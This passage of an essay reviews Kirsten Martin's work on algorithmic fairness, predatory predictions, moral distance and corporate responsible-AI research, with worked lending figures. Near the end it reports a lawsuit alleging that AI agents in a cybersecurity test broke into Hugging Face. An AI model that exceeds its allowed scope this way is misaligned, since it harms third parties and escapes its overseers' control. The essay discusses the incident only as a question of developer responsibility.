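More recent work generally finds that people want a human involved. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), Haim and Yogev ran an experiment with 1,213 American adults and found that explanations, hearings, notices and human involvement all made government algorithms more acceptable. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments on child protection in Finland, where transparency and human discretion raised perceived legitimacy among both 3,245 citizens and 842 senior administrators. The citizens were a representative sample, unlike Martin and Waldman's respondents.

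Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) provides a better test for hiring. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. Unlike Martin and Waldman, they compared systems that had each feature with systems that lacked it.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
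|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | 27 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 29 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 16 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 13 |
| The system provides a meaningful explanation | 13 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 7 |

Like Martin and Waldman's respondents, job seekers preferred appeals over audits, but they liked audits better than no audits. The experiment also suggests why human oversight had mixed results earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that their scenarios specified who makes the decision, not who supervises. An applicant may care much more about having a recruiter make the decision than about having a professional somewhere in the company supervise the program.

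The value applicants placed on an appeal hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 30%. If they had wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. They may want to be able to challenge a decision whatever their chances of success, which fits Martin's view that a secret formula harms a defendant's dignity as well as his prospects. But they may also have doubted that appeals would work in a system with so many errors, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

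### Accepted and justified

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered algorithms less fair than human judges, but the gap disappeared (or, among Black liberals, narrowed) when a human gave the algorithm's recommendation even a minimal review. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a flawed program look legitimate. That reviewer could also take the blame for the program's mistakes, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

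*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that people working with an algorithm produced smaller racial and economic disparities in investigations than the algorithm would have alone. But a survey respondent who reads that a professional oversees a decision can't tell whether the oversight works.

Martin and Waldman say they are not defending the use of algorithms to make decisions about people, or claiming that any form of governance they tested makes this use legitimate in a democratic society. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) treat Martin and Waldman's work as an example of research on descriptive legitimacy, which concerns whether people believe that someone is entitled to make a decision, as distinct from normative legitimacy, which concerns whether that person really is entitled to make it.

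Public beliefs about legitimacy are often wrong. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct was exposed. Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is especially likely to misjudge algorithms, because people wrongly assume they are objective, grow used to them and often cannot inspect them. Stone and Mittelstadt still think measuring beliefs is useful, since public disapproval can force companies to change, as it did in the campaigns against sweatshops.

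### Limits on inputs and uses

Despite this caution, Martin and Waldman suggest that lawmakers consider limits on what information algorithms may use and what firms may use them for, rather than procedural safeguards. Their best evidence is that nothing they tested made up for the use of race.

But respondents could object to the use of race because the scenario told them about it. A real applicant who is rejected gets no such explanation. To enforce a ban on certain inputs, someone has to find out what data the program used and whether another fact, such as a postcode, is standing in for race. That takes records, audits and people with the authority to investigate. Martin's account of good design, in which people can identify, judge and correct mistakes, also supports such procedures.

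The ratings are also a poor guide to what a ban should cover, because respondents learned that race had played a part but not which groups had benefited. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that distinguished algorithms favouring historically disadvantaged groups from those favouring historically advantaged ones. A simple ban on using race would prohibit both. The moral case against racial discrimination would hold even if respondents had approved of it.

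The evidence for limiting what algorithms are used for is weaker, because pivotal decisions lost about as many points when people made them. A legislator who wanted to keep algorithms out of hiring would need another reason, such as the algorithms' error rates or the difficulty of challenging their decisions.

Martin and Waldman also criticise the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation for relying on procedure. Yet for certain fully automated decisions, the regulation gives people a right to human intervention and a right to contest the result, which is close to the appeal that did best in their surveys. Their criticism fits New York City's law on hiring algorithms better. Wang and colleagues explain that the law requires a bias audit and a notice telling applicants how to request an alternative process, but does not require employers to provide that process.

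## 2022 to 2026: the textbook, predictive analytics and the conduct of AI companies

New York's law leaves most decisions about a hiring program to the people who build and buy it, many of whom study at business schools. Martin (2022) collects readings for them in *Ethics of Data and Analytics*. The book's 11 chapters combine press reports with work from philosophy, law and social science, and include her own cases and essays.

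In the chapter on fairness, for example, students read ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, then extracts from three political philosophers. Robert Nozick asks whether people acquired what they have justly. John Rawls asks what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Michael Walzer argues that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, so an advantage in one part of life should not carry over into another. Walzer's argument is the closest of the three to Martin's own complaint about the COMPAS questionnaire.

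In Notre Dame's *New anthology by ND TEC director Kirsten Martin explores ethics of data*, Martin says that classic theories of fairness, power, privacy and autonomy best clarify the problems of data analytics. Most of her cases are about designing technology better, and she does not propose replacing it with human decisions.

### The Stanford vaccine list

The book opens with an article by Eileen Guo and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review about an algorithm that Stanford's hospitals used in December 2020 to decide which staff would get their first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine. The list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treat patients on the wards, but it did include some senior doctors who were not seeing patients in person.

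The algorithm was a simple formula that awarded points for age, the infection rate in a person's job and department, and priorities set out in state guidance. Residents are mostly young, so they received fewer points for age. They also rotate between departments, so many had no fixed location to enter. The formula did not directly include whether someone worked with Covid patients.

Managers apologised and blamed a complex algorithm, but people at Stanford had chosen every rule in it. Including age was sensible because older people were more likely to die of Covid, but it conflicted with protecting those with the most exposure, so someone had to weigh the two aims.

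The same chapter includes an extract from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's work on bias in computer systems, which distinguishes bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that emerges when people use a system in a new setting. The missing location looks like a technical limit, since the formula could not represent a doctor who moves between wards. In Martin's terms, the residents were victims of a category mistake, which anyone could have caught by counting the residents on the list before the hospital released it.

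### The technological imperative

Martin's own contribution to that chapter is "Algorithmic Bias and Corporate Responsibility: How Companies Hide behind the False Veil of the ...". The technological imperative is the idea that technology advances by its own force, so that people can only adapt to it. Martin argues that companies rely on this idea when they present algorithms as evolving by themselves, simply more efficient, or too complicated to examine. According to a summary by ND TEC, the Notre Dame centre she directed at the time, her answer is that once people acknowledge the values designers build into an algorithm, they can identify which corporation is responsible for those values.

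Martin and Villegas-Galaviz (2023), in *AI and Corporate Responsibility*, give the example of a mortgage program that learns from past approvals and rejections. The data are complete for some kinds of applicant and have gaps for others. The developer can collect more data, send applicants with gaps to a human underwriter, or let the program treat a gap as a bad sign. To choose the most efficient option, the developer still has to decide whose time and money count.

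A result can also appear automatic when it is not. In February 2023 TikTok admitted that employees could bypass its algorithm to promote particular videos. Martin objected that people like to think a trending video has "earned it". Her complaint seems to have been that users did not know employees were choosing videos, rather than that employees were involved at all, since she had criticised Facebook in 2016 for removing staff from its trending news.

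Claims of inevitability have since become common in arguments about AI. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes how businesses and workers hear that they will fall behind without generative AI. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied in an interview with the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to build and who benefits.

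The claim of inevitability has some merit. If one mortgage lender refuses to automate, its competitors will probably automate anyway, and it may lose business to them. This competition explains why mortgage programs exist, but it explains much less about why a particular program marks down people with incomplete records. Martin needs only the second point to hold the developer responsible. Competition becomes an obstacle when careful design costs more, and Martin includes an essay by the economist Robert Frank on whether socially responsible firms can survive it.

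Martin herself takes the optimistic view, in Pragmatic Institute's *Ethics and Data with Kristen Martin*, that businesses are better off in the long term "if they act in a way that people can trust". That is plausible when customers can see how a firm behaves and go elsewhere. Her next major paper is about firms that profit because the people they harm can neither see how the firms behave nor go elsewhere.

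### Predatory predictions

In *Predatory predictions and the ethics of predictive analytics*, Martin (2023) describes a kind of mistake that makes a program look more accurate. A firm predicts that someone is a bad risk and penalises them for it. The penalty helps to bring about the bad outcome, and the firm records a correct prediction. By contrast, a careful lender could find the mistakes a program makes when it marks people down for missing records.

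The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Martin also explains who gains from such prophecies.

Suppose a lender's program flags 200 borrowers as likely to default, and 40 of them would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges all 200 a higher rate, some can't afford the payments, and 80 default. The lender earns $100 in interest from each borrower who repays at the ordinary rate and $400 from each who repays at the higher rate. It loses $400 on each default.

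| | Ordinary rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged borrowers | 200 | 200 |
| Defaults | 40 | 80 |
| Flags that appear correct (precision) | 20% | 40% |
| Interest from those who repay | $16,000 | $48,000 |
| Losses on defaults | $16,000 | $32,000 |
| Lender's profit | $0 | $16,000 |

The program's measured precision has doubled, although it is no better at predicting. The lender is $16,000 better off, 40 more people have defaulted, and the 120 who repaid have paid an extra $36,000 in total. If the lender trains its next program on these results, people who resemble the 40 will look riskier than they are.

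Martin is right to say only that firms *can* have a market incentive to make such predictions, because a lender that lost more than $800 on each default would do better to charge the ordinary rate. A prediction can also be predatory without anyone planning it. A manager who compares two versions of a program and keeps the one with the better record may choose the more harmful one in good faith. The philosophers King and Mertens (2023) make the related point that when a prediction is self-fulfilling, nothing alerts anyone to a mistake.

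Martin identifies three wrongs here. The firm deceives stakeholders, such as an investor or a bank that licenses the program, by inflating the program's accuracy. It diminishes people's individuality by treating them as instances of a category. It also exercises arbitrary power by burdening less powerful people for its own benefit. The third wrong seems the most basic to me, because a lender that published the true 20% figure would no longer deceive anyone but would still push 40 people into default.

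Computer scientists have a formal version of the problem, called performative prediction. In ordinary machine learning, a developer picks the model θ with the smallest average error on a fixed population. If the model changes people's behaviour, the population depends on the model, and the developer's average error becomes

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on one person's data z and D(θ) is the population that results from using θ. A firm can lower this number by learning, which means fitting its model to people as they are, or by steering, which means changing people until they fit the model. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that cites Martin's paper, connects steering with the market power of digital platforms. A firm that can steer a great many people has less need to understand them.

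### Could firms meet her duties?

Martin derives three duties from this. Firms should distinguish a program's predictive power from the effect of the treatment, bear more of the burden that results from putting people in a penalised category, and justify both the individual predictions and the use of prediction at all.

A lender could meet the first by experiment, choosing 100 of the 200 flagged borrowers at random and charging them the ordinary rate. On the figures above, about 20 of them would default, compared with 40 of the 100 who pay the higher rate. The difference of 20 percentage points is the estimated effect of the higher rate. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 to 32 points, which is enough to show that the higher rate does harm, but not how much. With 2,000 flagged borrowers, the interval would narrow to roughly 16 to 24 points.

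Such experiments are practical. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with a South African lender that mailed 58,000 loan offers at randomly assigned interest rates, then lowered the rate for some of the people who accepted. They wanted to know how much repayment depended on the kinds of borrower a rate attracts and how much on the loan's terms, which is close to what Martin asks for.

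If the lender was going to charge all 200 the higher rate, a lottery for interest rates benefits half of them and leaves nobody worse off. Testing is harder in other settings. A hospital can't withdraw precautions from patients it believes to be in danger just to test its program. An employer can't see how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so a test would mean hiring some of the people the program rejected. Sometimes a firm can avoid a lottery by comparing people just above and just below its cut-off, who are nearly alike apart from the penalty, but this measures the effect only for people near the cut-off.

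Bearing the costs is a harder duty to meet. The lender knows that the higher rate caused about 40 of the 80 defaults but not which 40. It could refund the extra interest to everyone who repays, but this would cost $36,000 and turn a $16,000 profit into a $20,000 loss. A lender required to do this would go back to the ordinary rate, which is the purpose of the requirement. But no lender has a commercial reason to give the refunds voluntarily, and Martin's 2015 proposals for the data industry had the same weakness. Regulators could require the experiments and publish the results, which would also give the subjects evidence to support their complaints.

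In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further than Martin on justification. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. Both positions require firms to justify their systems, but they differ in practice when a firm offers no justification. The stricter rule seems better suited to harms that appear as successes in the firm's own records.

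### Moral distance

The people who set the higher rate do not have to meet any borrowers, and Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023) argue in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* that this makes unethical decisions easier. They take the term "moral distance" from earlier work on war, bureaucracy and corporate fraud, and use it for the gap between people who act and people who bear the consequences.

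They distinguish two kinds of distance. Proximity distance can be physical, temporal or cultural. A university that converts foreign grades by a fixed formula creates cultural distance. In Spain only one student in twenty gets the top grade, so the formula may make a good Spanish applicant look mediocre. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, from complex processes in which each person does a small part, and from what they call principlism, a blind attachment to rules. The university applies the same formula to every applicant on a principle of fairness, but doing so treats Spanish applicants unfairly.

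Their main example is Amazon, which rated delivery drivers by algorithm and dismissed them by automated email. One driver was dismissed after the company's app had rated her work "great". A human manager would have had to dismiss her in person, and might have driven the route and known what the figures meant.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment on AI. Some older evidence on the effect of physical distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which 65% of participants gave what they believed was the maximum electric shock to a man in another room, but only 30% did so when they had to hold his hand on the plate. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported that people cheated more at reporting dice rolls when they could delegate the task to a machine, most of all when they only had to set it a general goal. Cheating an experimenter differs from firing a driver, but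 the finding supports the idea that delegation makes people less scrupulous.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin propose the ethics of care as a remedy. The psychologist Carol Gilligan developed it in reply to Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral development rested on a study of 84 boys and ranked reasoning from universal principles at the top. Gilligan defended moral reasoning that starts from relationships and particular needs. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin take four ideas from this tradition: interdependent relationships, context, vulnerability and voice. For instance, a university that wants to drop a student with falling grades would find out whether she is looking after a sick parent, and would hear from her before deciding.

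Villegas-Galaviz and Martin concede that distance can make decisions more impartial, but they give this too little weight. They mention that one dismissed driver was an army veteran. His service has no bearing on whether his parcels arrived late, and a manager who went easier on him because of it would be unfair to another driver with the same record. A locked apartment building, by contrast, can explain a late delivery. Care ethics needs a way to separate facts that correct the record from facts that only arouse sympathy, and they deliberately offer no checklist.

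Another difficulty is deciding whom a firm should care about most. They quote a principle from the business ethicists Brian Burton and Craig Dunn that a firm should first make sure its least advantaged stakeholders come to no harm, and may then favour those with whom it has a close relationship. A rejected applicant has no relationship with the developer of a hiring program, so the principle protects the applicant only if a wrongful rejection counts as harm. Martin's earlier work implies that it does. She also took up the question of whom a firm should care about in *Who Counts in Business Ethics*, a 2023 article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, and in the textbook, where she favours critical theories about who holds power and who is left at the margins.

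Voice is the easiest of the four ideas to put into practice. Amazon could have let drivers contest a dismissal before it took effect. Job seekers in the 2026 hiring experiment wanted similar appeals.

### What AI companies publish and what they do

The textbook's last chapter includes Martin's case "Google Research: Who Is Responsible for Ethics of AI?" In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of AI who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left the company after a dispute over its objections to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google said that she had resigned.

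Martin later studied this question quantitatively. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Nur Ahmed, Amit Das, Martin and Kawshik Banerjee analysed millions of research papers and patent citations. They found that most AI firms published little or no research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, and that leading firms published far less of it than conventional AI research. The firms' work also covered a narrower range of topics than universities' work, and their patents seldom cited the responsible-AI literature.

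These findings cover the period up to 2024. Publications are also an imperfect measure of conduct, because a firm can test its products thoroughly and keep the results private, or publish excellent papers on fairness that its product teams never read. The patent citations are a little closer to practice because they show what inventors drew on, but a patent is a legal document, and an engineer may use an idea without citing it. The study is better evidence that firms share little of what they know. In Martin's view, this is itself a failing, because outsiders can't judge or correct mistakes that a firm has studied in private.

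*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of what happens inside companies, published between 2019 and August 2025, which used interviews, surveys, workshops and observation. Companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but few of these fit the product, field or stage of development where they are used. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin would expect this from principlism. The finding also suggests that counting a company's principles would be an even worse measure of its conduct than counting its papers. However, practitioners who describe their own work have reasons to make it look good.

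Martin has written little about catastrophic risks from AI, and her examples are mostly loans, jobs, criminal sentences and personal data. Her argument may still apply to newer systems. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state says the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

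This paragraph is an inference from Martin's 2018 paper, not her own statement. Martin blames developers whose designs shut other people out of a decision. OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test, so there was no separate user to share the blame, and Hugging Face had no part in the arrangement. Even if nobody could have predicted what the agents would do, her account would excuse OpenAI only in part, because it still chose how closely people would watch the agents and whether anyone could stop them in time. California law determines whether those choices also make OpenAI liable.
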